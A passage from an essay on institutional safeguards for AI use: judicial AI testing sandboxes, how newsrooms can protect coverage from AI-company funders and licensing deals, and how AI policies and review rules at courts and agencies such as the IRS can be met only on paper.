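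The cost seems manageable. Stanford's version serves nearly 40,000 students and staff with one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, very roughly a dollar or two per person. Courts would probably spend more on security and training.

State courts already have something similar. In January 2025 the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) opened a private testing environment with a chatbot that NCSC's *AI sandbox* describes as based on ChatGPT. According to NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025), the centre created the environment through a partnership with the Thomson Reuters Institute and runs it in its own protected Microsoft cloud. Judges can practise there safely, but companies that sell to courts are closely involved. The proposed playground would give the judiciary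 more control over which models it compares.

A playground could also increase reliance on AI, because judges who get used to a tool there may want it for real cases. Judges would learn there about errors they can see, but not about errors shared by every model on offer. Courts would still need rules for deciding cases and some research done without AI.

### Protecting newsrooms from their funders

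For news organisations, the cheapest safeguard is to disclose all funding from AI companies, including money that comes through intermediaries. If OpenAI gives money to a nonprofit that pays a newspaper's reporter, the newspaper would name OpenAI as well as the nonprofit in every story about OpenAI or its competitors, since a funder may also benefit from criticism of a rival. A public list of funding amounts and renewal dates would let researchers test whether coverage becomes gentler as a contract nears its end.

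This is a proposal, and its main weakness is that disclosure appears only beside published stories, so readers learn nothing about an investigation that an editor dropped. Having several funders deals more directly with the editor's fear. If the nonprofit site in the earlier example replaced its $200,000 grant with $20,000 from each of ten funders, losing one would cost it 2% of its budget. But ten small grants take more work to win and report on, and they protect the site much less if half of them come from the same AI company through different nonprofits.

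The best evidence that varied income helps keep news outlets independent is indirect. Fund companies' advertising seemed to sway personal finance magazines but not two large newspapers with many other advertisers.

Collective bargaining can stop a newspaper's coverage from affecting its licence fee. An AI company negotiating with one publisher can punish a hostile editor by offering less, but a single critical story has little effect on a price negotiated with a whole industry. According to the Reuters Institute, almost all Danish news organisations, including the public broadcaster, negotiate through DPCMO, a body they set up in 2021. DPCMO has interim agreements with several search engines but not with OpenAI, and no Danish news organisation has signed separately with OpenAI.

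The Danish publishers have stayed united but haven't yet received a fee from OpenAI. In February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against the company for training on its members' articles. This creates a new problem for coverage, because nearly every Danish newspaper now has an interest in DPCMO winning. In a country whose publishers dealt with OpenAI separately, OpenAI would have paid some newspapers, others would be suing it, and others would have no stake.

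Other groups bind their members less. The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian and other British publishers founded SPUR to develop shared technical standards and a licensing framework, but its members can still make their own deals. The RSL Collective, which has about 1,500 media members worldwide, plans to offer AI companies one licence for all its members' content at a single price. The licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it, so it offers no evidence about coverage. The collective's members can also opt out of licences with particular AI companies, which protects their freedom but weakens the group's bargaining power.

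### Rules followed only on paper

An organisation can adopt any of these safeguards without changing much about how it works. Most of California's superior courts have policies on generative AI because the state's Judicial Council requires one before a court uses the technology, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The policies show that the courts met the requirement, but not how their judges use the tools.

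A rule that examiners must decide before seeing the AI report is just as easy to evade. A hurried examiner can type "no concerns", unlock the report and copy its conclusion. This may show in the log if she made her first entry ten seconds after opening a 200-page file. Planted faults would be a stronger test, because she would have to find something the agency already knew was in the file. An outside audit office could also re-examine a few of the sampled files, so that the agency was not the only judge of its own checks.

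Outside review can have some effect. In 2024 GAO criticised the IRS for stopping its traditional random sampling before evaluating the AI method that replaced it. The IRS agreed to improve its documentation and had completed much of the work by August 2025. But according to GAO, IRS officials said in May 2025 that a process for checking model updates was on hold because of competing priorities.

Karanicolas suggests a central body with technical experts and the power to make agencies comply, but concedes that it is hard to find an American model with enough binding power to overcome determined agency resistance. More narrowly, a legislature could set a minimum number of cases that each agency must handle without AI, and pay for them. An agency that wanted to cut the sample, as the IRS did, would then have to ask for permission.
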